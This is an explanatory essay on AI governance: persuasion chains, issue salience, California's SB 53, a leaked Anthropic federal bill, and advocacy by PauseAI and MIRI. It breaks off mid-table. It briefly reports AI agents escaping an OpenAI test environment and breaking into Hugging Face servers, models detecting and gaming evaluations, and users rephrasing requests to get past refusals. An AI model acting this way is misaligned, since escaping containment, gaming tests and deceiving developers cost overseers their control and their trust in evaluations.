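# The role of policy, public communication and public understanding in managing AI risk

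## How policy and communication are supposed to reduce AI risk

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of that work is engineering, but engineers do not decide alone whether a company applies what they find. A second body of work therefore deals with AI governance, which is the laws, standards, institutions and commitments that shape how people build and use AI. Policy specialists draft rules and brief officials, while communication specialists tell the public what might go wrong. Both expect their work to lead AI companies to behave more safely, but that depends on many assumptions about people and governments.

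### What the risks are and who decides about them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, for example when employers need fewer junior staff.

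Public debate mostly uses a cruder split between near-term harms and existential risk. Near-term harms are those that AI causes now or soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, bias and fraud. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* that crime, false information and failures in critical systems already do real damage, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Lesser failures of control have already happened. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

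Technical safety work addresses these problems in the model itself. Engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it for dangerous abilities before release, monitor its use afterwards and study its inner workings. They usually combine several safeguards because each one can fail. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Developers must also choose to use the safeguards, which means paying for tests, running them honestly and holding back a profitable model that fails. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most risk management of this kind was still voluntary in early 2026.

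Others can limit a developer's freedom to skip a safety test. A legislature can make the test compulsory, and a regulator then decides what counts as passing and whether to investigate a company that skips it. Courts can strike down the law, or make a company pay for harm that a test would have caught. Voters choose the legislators, usually based on issues other than AI.

### From a warning to a safer product

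A campaign to warn the public tries to influence all of these people from outside. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) outline how this works. Messages make AI a higher priority for the public, which creates "policy demand", and that demand makes regulation possible. In more detail, the route has seven steps.

1. People hear the warning. Many never will.
2. They believe it, unless they take it for hype or science fiction.
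3. They come to rank it as important, next to prices, health care and everything else.
4. They act on it by voting, writing to a representative, giving money or marching.
5. Officials respond, although they may suspect that voters will forget, or may hear more from the other side.
6. A legislature or agency adopts a rule. It may be weaker than the campaigners wanted, or address a different risk.
7. Developers change what they do. This depends on enforcement, and on whether the rule demands something that really makes the product safer.

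The first five steps consist of opinion, activity or talk. The sixth is the first to produce a governance outcome, meaning a change in a law, an official decision, a binding commitment or its enforcement.

Psychologists have a formal version of the early part. William McGuire divided persuasion within a single person into twelve steps, from exposure to the message through understanding, yielding and remembering to acting and making the new position part of oneself. Reaching any step depends on success at all the earlier ones, according to the summary of his model in The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*. Barry, in *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a history of such models in advertising, describes the same idea in terms of conditional probability: the chance of each step is the chance that it happens given that the previous one did. The seven steps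 above then multiply:

P(safer conduct) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × … × P(step 7, given 1 to 6)

If every factor were 80%, an invented and rather generous figure, the product would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Now suppose that an experiment proved one message to be perfectly believable, so that the second factor rose to 100%. The product would rise to 26%. Good evidence about belief is worth having, but it leaves the other six factors exactly as uncertain as they were. (McGuire's twelve steps all fit inside the first four of these seven, before any official has done anything.)

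The multiplied estimate is too pessimistic in some respects. Campaigners can try again, and five independent attempts, each with a 21% chance of success, would give a 69% chance that at least one succeeds, though attempts by the same people with the same message are hardly independent. A law can also pass without most of the public going through every step. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one subject. Such groups can be small, but their members vote, donate and write letters, which helps explain why gun control fails in the United States despite majority support.

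The order of the steps can also vary. Barry recounts how Michael Ray and colleagues argued in 1973 that people sometimes act first, then adopt an attitude that fits what they did, then take in information that supports that attitude. By analogy, a voter might back a candidate because of their position on taxes and later adopt their views on AI. The analogy is loose because the research was about shoppers.

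Researchers have separately studied what happens after a law passes. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined a US federal agency's troubled attempt to carry out its policy in Oakland, California. According to the summary of their book in Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation*, they calculated that the chance of success falls sharply as the number of required clearances grows, even under nearly ideal conditions. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) argues that changes in people's behaviour solve problems, and that policies only set out what should happen.

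Qiao and colleagues graded AI governance in 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The grades cover only publicly documented arrangements, so even a high grade would not show whether any developer behaves differently as a result.

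### The shorter route

Specialists can also try to persuade officials directly, without involving the public. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues for doing much more of this. It sorts policymakers by level. Those at level 0 know that serious people see a big problem, those at level 1 are convinced of existential risk, those at level 2 push for safety, and those at level 3 keep pushing even when they are alone or have something to lose. The aim is to persuade the 100 to 1,000 people who set, enforce and explain policy, including advisers, staffers and journalists. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), and roughly three had reached level 3. These are one advocate's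 estimates, and the author tells readers to discount them accordingly.

The *International AI Safety Report* is another example of this route. Over 100 experts contributed to it to give governments a shared understanding of the risks. It does not recommend any particular policy.

A conversation with an official replaces the first four steps of the public route, but the last three remain. A persuaded minister still needs votes in parliament, and a law needs an office willing to enforce it. The CeSIA author thinks it entirely plausible that the European Union's AI Act will bring no meaningful penalties, even for clear violations, unless politicians come to care more. Opponents also meet with officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a campaign group's count that, of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil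 society. In practice the two routes probably need each other, because an official who wants to act is safer when voters support the proposal, and a mobilized public needs a specific proposal to support.

### Concern, knowledge, preference and salience

Surveys about AI can measure concern, knowledge, policy preferences or salience, and readers easily confuse them. Consider an invented respondent, Dana. She tells a pollster that she worries a great deal about AI, which is concern. Her knowledge is slight, since she could not say what a frontier model is or whether her state has a law about one. She thinks the government should make companies test their models before release, which is a policy preference. In November she votes for a candidate who promises cheaper health insurance and opposes AI rules. Her vote is consistent with her views because AI has low salience for her, meaning that it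 ranks far down among the things she cares about or votes on. A headline saying that voters want AI regulation would describe her correctly, but a candidate could ignore it without losing her vote.

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the standard model of voting behind this. A voter measures how far each candidate stands from her position on each issue, multiplies each distance by the weight she gives the issue, adds up the results, and votes for the candidate with the smaller total. Suppose Dana gives health costs 90% of the weight and AI 10%, and that the distances are as follows.

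| | Distance on health costs | Distance on AI | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 8 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 |

Dana votes for A, although B agrees with her completely about AI. She would switch only if the weight she gives AI rose above 27%, which could happen without any change in her views on AI. A campaign that made her more worried about AI but left that weight at 10% would change her answers in opinion polls but not her vote.

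Salience is also the hardest of the four to measure. Pollsters usually ask for "the most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much an issue matters to people with how badly things are going. Between 1973 and 2000, for example, Americans named the economy more often when it weakened. Since problems compete for the top place, AI could also climb the list merely because inflation fell. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) found that a new wording of the question revealed more concern about global warming and the environment. The main alternative is to ask people how important an issue is to them personally, but Good Authority points out that a respondent can then call every issue very important.

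### Four views of the weakest link

People who take AI risk seriously disagree about where effort is most needed. Some think the main constraint is technical. A law cannot usefully require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and pre-release tests still predict real-world risk poorly.

Others think the shortage is of policy expertise and officials willing to use it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that companies are not using well-known precautions, and that under competitive pressure only enforcement will change this.

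A third group says that the public must be warned, because officials will otherwise listen to a rich industry. The open letters of 2023 and 2025 were attempts to warn the public. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that public pressure is needed but doubt that talk of extinction will produce it.

Others believe that public alarm does harm. The policy analyst Dean Ball fears that hasty rules will lock in the wrong approach, and the researcher Richard Ngo fears that awareness without concrete proposals feeds a race to build AI. The same essay describes both objections and offers replies.

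### What each kind of evidence can show

Polls show how common an opinion is at a given moment and, if the wording stays the same, whether it is spreading, but they can't establish what caused it. Wide support for regulation in a poll is also weak evidence that people would give up something else to get it.

Randomised experiments test whether a message causes people to change their answers. Researchers choose at random who sees the message, so any later difference in answers between the two groups is due to the message or to chance. The setting is artificial, however, because participants have agreed to read, so the message doesn't have to compete for their attention. Researchers also often ask their questions only minutes later, before participants have heard an opposing argument.

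Not every message test (a study that compares how people respond to different messages on one issue) is designed this way. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. This method ranks the messages well, but it cannot show that the top message persuades anyone, because one message would rank first even if all 18 were weak. The researchers also did not track whether anyone later signed a petition or called a representative. Their conclusion that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change" goes well beyond what they tested.

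Before-and-after surveys study people in ordinary life, around the time of a real event such as a film, an accident or an open letter. But other things that happen in the same weeks may also affect the answers. A comparison group that missed the event helps, although people who didn't see a film about AI may differ from those who did.

Case histories cover the later steps. They use drafts, votes, correspondence and interviews to reconstruct how a particular rule came about, and can show, for example, that a minister changed a clause after a particular meeting. But there are few of them, and the people interviewed have reasons to claim credit. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy outcome since 1945. This figure doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the groups that tried and failed.

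Political scientists compare opinion and policy across many issues and years to estimate responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes because public opinion has changed. Causation is hard to show because opinion and policy may also move together when both respond to the same event, or when politicians change their positions first and their voters follow.

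## What engineers and policy specialists each contribute

Whether engineers or lawmakers are holding AI safety back depends partly on what a law requires. A legislature can order companies to publish how they manage a danger even if no safeguard exists yet. So far, American state laws on frontier models have mostly imposed this kind of requirement.

### The case that technical work comes first

In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt summarizes the technical view as "we can't regulate what we can't measure". His examples come from other industries. American regulators could set fuel-economy standards because a chassis dynamometer, which simulates road resistance, gave repeatable readings. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the European Union then required satellite-verified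 standards for imported fossil fuels.

AI has few instruments of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to evaluate their models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, creates a similar expectation. But Steinhardt writes that without tests outsiders can repeat, developers largely define how to measure their own systems, and the results are hard to compare. Good tests also take a lot of work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, often spends months of staff time on a single set, partly because people have to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with Steinhardt's general thesis in his newsletter Import AI, though both men have built teams that measure AI and could be expected to favor it.

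Policymakers have sometimes promoted technical measures before it was clear that they worked. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gives the example of watermarking, a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated material. If rewording a text removes the signal, a company can comply fully with a watermarking law without making readers any better at recognising AI-generated text. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argues more generally that existing regulatory proposals urgently need targeted technical research if they are to work.

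Steinhardt also argues that lower costs can make safer practices easier to adopt. Cheap pasteurization made safe milk the default, and cheap wind and solar power meant that cutting emissions no longer required fighting economic incentives. He hopes that cheap evaluation would do the same for AI oversight. Secure hardware might let an auditor analyse a model without being able to copy it, which would remove one of the companies' main objections to audits. If he is right, engineering can reduce the need to force companies to accept oversight, because accepting it would already be in their financial interest.

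A hasty law might also require the wrong test. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that once people know how they are being assessed, they aim at the measure and neglect what it stood for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this to AI through the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI developer could cheat in the same way. A model can also learn to perform for the test without anyone intending it, and frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently included several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. If a legislature had defined a safe model in 2023 as one that passed a particular benchmark, later models might have passed from memory and would have counted as safe under the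 law until someone amended it.

Some people conclude that rules should wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Dean Ball, who fears hasty rules, turned the idea into a bill. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

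*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks entirely, so the first rules should produce evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes following roughly that order. He writes that the company backed transparency laws in 2025 so that the evidence they produced could shape more precise ones, and that it wants binding regulation because "now the risks are clearly here". The technical argument is therefore strong against a law that prescribes a particular test or result, but much weaker against one that makes companies disclose what they know.

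### Risks that lie outside the model

Researchers use "sociotechnical" for the idea that what a system does is inseparable from the people, institutions and places around it. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, mention AI tools for managing forests and wildfires. The tools help planners understand a wide area but offer little to field workers who already know the ground, a difference that testing the software alone would not reveal.

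Better measurement does not necessarily prevent harm, because the motive can remain. A more precise dynamometer, for example, would not have changed why Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests. Steinhardt concedes that safety work inside a company does little to change the incentives of AI development, because commercial pressure and the race with competitors ultimately set the leadership's priorities. Oversight can also be weak after a model's release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that far more money and attention go into testing before release than into monitoring systems' performance afterwards.

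The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to the habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It would then cover work on bias, privacy and economic harm, and researchers would judge each project by how much harm it might prevent. Their argument concerns the field's boundaries and doesn't show that any particular policy works. The 2024 position paper that called for more technical research also rejects purely technical solutions, because governing AI involves choices between values. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but that estimate doesn't determine how much of the risk the public should accept in return for a useful product.

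The two camps also disagree about what is holding back regulation. Steinhardt thinks that voters and policymakers already want to regulate but lack the tools to do it well, while the CeSIA essay discussed earlier argues that the precautions exist and the political will is missing. Each is probably right about different rules. Congress needed a way to measure fuel economy to write the fuel-economy standards of 1975, but it acted only after an oil embargo.

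### What policy specialists do

Once engineers have built a reliable test for a dangerous ability, someone still has to decide which companies must run it. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed limits of 10²⁵ operations plus either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. A hypothetical start-up with no customers and a $3 billion research budget would escape SB 53's heavier duties but could fall under Anthropic's proposal. Disputes about such details have been a significant obstacle to legislation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank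 CSIS.

Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with less computing power, that model will fall below the threshold. A threshold based on what the model can do would avoid this problem, but it requires a trustworthy test, which is harder than counting computing power. SB 53 keeps the cruder measure and requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

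Drafters must then assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under SB 53, a safety employee who alleges retaliation for reporting a danger must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons without the report. If the employee carried the whole burden, she would have to prove her manager's motives.

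Someone also has to receive reports and act on them. California made its Office of Emergency Services responsible for incident reports and its Attorney General responsible for lawsuits. Under a federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, accident reports would instead go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The choice is between an emergency office with experience of disasters and a center with experience testing AI models.

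A new rule must fit existing law. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a federal AI safety bill, Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before anyone has spoken. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, was not much impressed by the source, but concluded that the field needs people who can tell which bills a court would throw out. SB 53 contains several clauses that fit it to existing law. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, it overrides newer local rules on the same subject, and it includes the justification that the state constitution requires for exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

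Bills also need a coalition, and a technical finding helped Obernolte, a Republican, build one. He spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption, meaning that it would override state laws on the same subject. LawAI (2026), a legal research group, recounts that Trahan, the Democrat who finally agreed, gave the cyber capabilities of the AI model Mythos as her motive. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the two introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. Preemption had attracted some Republicans but put off others, including Representative Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

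### From a dangerous capability to a legal duty

SB 53 shows how these choices work together. Northlight, an invented company, had $2 billion in revenue last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is a "large frontier developer" under the law. Its testers now find that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

Northlight's lawyers turn first to the definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text, gives in full. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The company's model must be liable to contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

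- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Northlight's finding seems to fit the first of these, but the definition excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The lawyers therefore have to ask the engineers how much the model adds to what a novice could find anyway, and the engineers need an experiment to find out.

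The law requires Northlight to publish a framework that describes how it sets its own danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It doesn't specify which experiment to run or which result is too dangerous. Northlight must follow the framework, which is how the finding creates a legal duty. If Northlight commits in it to a certain filter for any model with this ability, releasing the model without the filter breaks the law. The state will have much more trouble proving a breach if Northlight commits only to "appropriate measures". Northlight can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

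The law does not allow the state to stop Northlight from releasing the model, but it requires Northlight to publish a report at release that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Northlight may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. If it only uses the model internally, it must send summaries of any risk assessments of that use to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

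The finding is not a "critical safety incident" either. Northlight must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the term covers only four things. The first two are stealing or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of the model, each only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is the model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, an escape like the one that ended in Hugging Face's servers would count as loss of control only if somebody was killed or injured. It might still count as deception, depending on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring.

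If Northlight's managers drop the promised filter, an engineer whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. Northlight may not punish her for reporting or make her sign a contract that forbids it. The company must also run an anonymous internal channel and report the disclosures made through it to directors every quarter. Colleagues in sales or product design don't have these protections and must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

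If the Attorney General sues and wins, a court can fine Northlight up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.05% of its yearly revenue, though several violations would add up. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group has a point, since no state inspector will ever test Northlight's model. Still, the state can now sue Northlight for breaking a safety promise that it could once have abandoned with no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

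### How wording changed the force of a federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block dangerous models, a power SB 53 does not grant, but safety advocates were furious because of how it was drafted.

California's SB 53 uses figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion to define the risks that a company has to plan for. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft borrows these figures to limit when the government may act. The draft also requires the risk to be foreseeable and "imminent", whereas SB 53 uses the word "material". In Northlight's case, the testers have shown that the model could help a terrorist, but nobody knows of a terrorist who is about to use it. That danger is material but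 not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, and a court could refuse to block the model for that reason alone.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to bring a case in court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

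Those evaluators are another weak point. The draft would require developers to use them, and they would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But they would only have to register with the department and certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of this danger in its June framework, calling it "evaluator shopping".

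| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing; agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | A range of options, including direct agency orders, or lawsuits with temporary measures in an emergency | Commerce must convince a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
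| State laws | Congress overrides them only if it passes a rigorous federal regime, and then narrowly | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | An agency may update guidance, with limits on its discretion | Commerce may not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model |

The Anthropic draft's other gaps matter more because it would override state laws. These include SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Hashim notes that it sets standards for evaluators. The Anthropic draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Once the draft became law,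 only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that a few offices had received the text, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that a new version would make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its own model. He defended a meaningful court test for blocking a model because the power to do so is large and open to abuse, but agreed that the test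 can't be so strict that nobody ever uses the power. He said the casualty figures came straight from Californian law, and he thought it was probably time to review them.

Cimino compared the emergency procedure with those for workplace safety and dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that a court can halt work at a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to block first and argue afterwards. But he also writes that the government had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. That lends some support to Cimino's worry about abuse. Mowshowitz's reply is weakest on the evaluators, because licensing the people who inspect models does not abuse a power to halt them, and Anthropic's own framework had raised the idea four months earlier.

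### What officials know and want

Few officials who vote on such texts can read them as closely as a specialist would. The best figures on what officials know come from lower levels of American government. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships across the United States, 524 in the spring of 2022 (the paper gives both April–May and May–June) and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

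Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their job, while 52% did not. 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Their support for government regulation of AI nevertheless rose from 56% to 74%.

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

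Over the same year, the share who expected AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. Across both waves, 80% favoured stricter data-privacy rules and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial.

These answers fit the view that officials lack expertise more than they lack good intentions. But officials who were asked about systems that are "safe, robust, and fair" did not have to choose between the three. The survey recorded how informed officials felt and did not test what they knew. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out that something other than ChatGPT caused the rise. The survey also left out state and federal officials, who write the laws on frontier models, and its second wave is more than three years old.

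### How expertise reaches government

Fellowships place specialists in a legislator's office or a government agency for a year or two, and an outside organisation often pays. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress as fellows since 1973, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service now does the same with AI specialists. In a secondment, an employer lends a specialist to the government for a fixed period. The European Union's AI Office uses seconded experts. Other specialists advise part-time, for example in the expert groups of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

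Some governments have hired their own technical staff. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US Commerce Department founded a similar institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These institutes can test models themselves, so officials depend less on what companies choose to tell them. In their first years, both worked mostly by agreement with the companies, and neither could order a developer to hold back a model.

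American states have relied more on committees. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. They coded the benefits and risks in each report and compared the risks with a research database. The reports consistently stressed benefits over risks, and discussed risks briefly, in general terms and one at a time. The researchers work in human-computer interaction and judged the reports against that field's literature, though they admit that neither the reports nor the literature offers an ideal view. They also cite a finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, but this may only be because states that already want to regulate are also the ones that set up committees.

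There is less evidence about fellowships. Programmes can count their placements and the government jobs that former fellows later get, but they cannot tell from either number whether a fellow helped an office write better laws. A fair test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that applied but did not get one, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through Horizon. Critics said that this shifted Washington's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from near-term harms, and that the resulting rules might suit the leading companies. Fellows take instructions from their host offices, which are free to ignore their advice. But a funder that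 decides which specialists are available still has influence, and a small office may have no other expert to ask.

Companies can offer even more help, since they know their own systems best and can afford lawyers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a governance proposal from OpenAI and found that the company had worked out preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the scheme would depend on. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. By Cimino's account, the Anthropic draft also began with a request from policymakers. Congress has its own professional drafters, but they write what an office requests, so somebody in that office has to know enough to ask for licensed evaluators.

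## The case for warning the public

People who want to warn the public expect most attempts to regulate AI to fail until voters care about the danger. For example, a congressional office may know enough to ask for licensed evaluators but decide not to because AI companies would object and few voters would notice either way. Those who favor warning the public also think that quiet persuasion has been too slow, and that people have a right to hear about a risk that a few companies are imposing on them.

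### Why some insiders went public

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, made the political case for warning the public. She had come from animal advocacy, where some campaigners negotiate with meat companies while others protest against them. The threat of protest makes companies more willing to promise something to the negotiators. Elmore calls negotiation the "inside game" and protest the "outside game", and thought that the AI safety movement was using only the inside game. Its members took jobs at AI companies or sought quiet influence in government, and the companies had little reason beyond goodwill to do as they asked. With public support, she argued, politicians could stand up to the industry's lobbyists, and outside testers would worry less about companies shutting them out.

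PauseAI wants an indefinite worldwide pause in the development of frontier models until it is safe to continue. Elmore sees this as a way to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their products are safe. At present, everyone else has to show that the products are dangerous.

Elmore's evidence that campaigns work comes from the movements against slavery and drunk driving and for women's suffrage. She admits that causation is hard to prove in such cases. All of these campaigns also won, so they don't show how often campaigns succeed. Even so, she argues, so few people were campaigning on AI that even a small chance of success would justify more of it. That argument holds only if campaigning does no serious harm, which her critics dispute.

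The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why it had changed course in 2023. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn in time how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Officials and the public had also become more willing to discuss extinction since the release of ChatGPT. For example, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened one forum by asking his guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it saw public communication as a way to help bring that about.

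In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI explained why it would speak bluntly. It feared that legislators, who normally trade concessions, would weaken any law against extinction risk until the law did nothing. It therefore wanted legislators to understand the danger for themselves and voters to call for action, because elected officials like to please voters. It also wrote that many people at more cautious organisations agreed with it in private but softened the message in public. MIRI accepted that it would lose some invitations by being blunt.

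This reasoning depends on MIRI's belief that only a worldwide shutdown will prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that laws like SB 53 could remove much of the risk has more to lose by refusing to compromise. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, dissented in the announcement. She expected technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and managers of AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI still went ahead with its appeal to the public. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) projected that it would spend $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, including most of its governance work.

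One argument for warning the public is that people have a right to know about the risk, whether or not the warning succeeds. Elmore writes that she would feel wrong keeping the warning from the public, and that raising awareness seems good in itself. By the same reasoning, people who live beside a chemical plant should be told what is in its tanks even if they cannot close it. But such a right would also cover doubts about the risk, so a warning that omits them is incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, reports that most AI experts say claims of imminent danger to the whole species have no scientific support.

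### What each warning asked for

Campaigners have asked for very different things since 2015, and some of the mildest requests attracted the most powerful signatories.

| Date | Warning | Request | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
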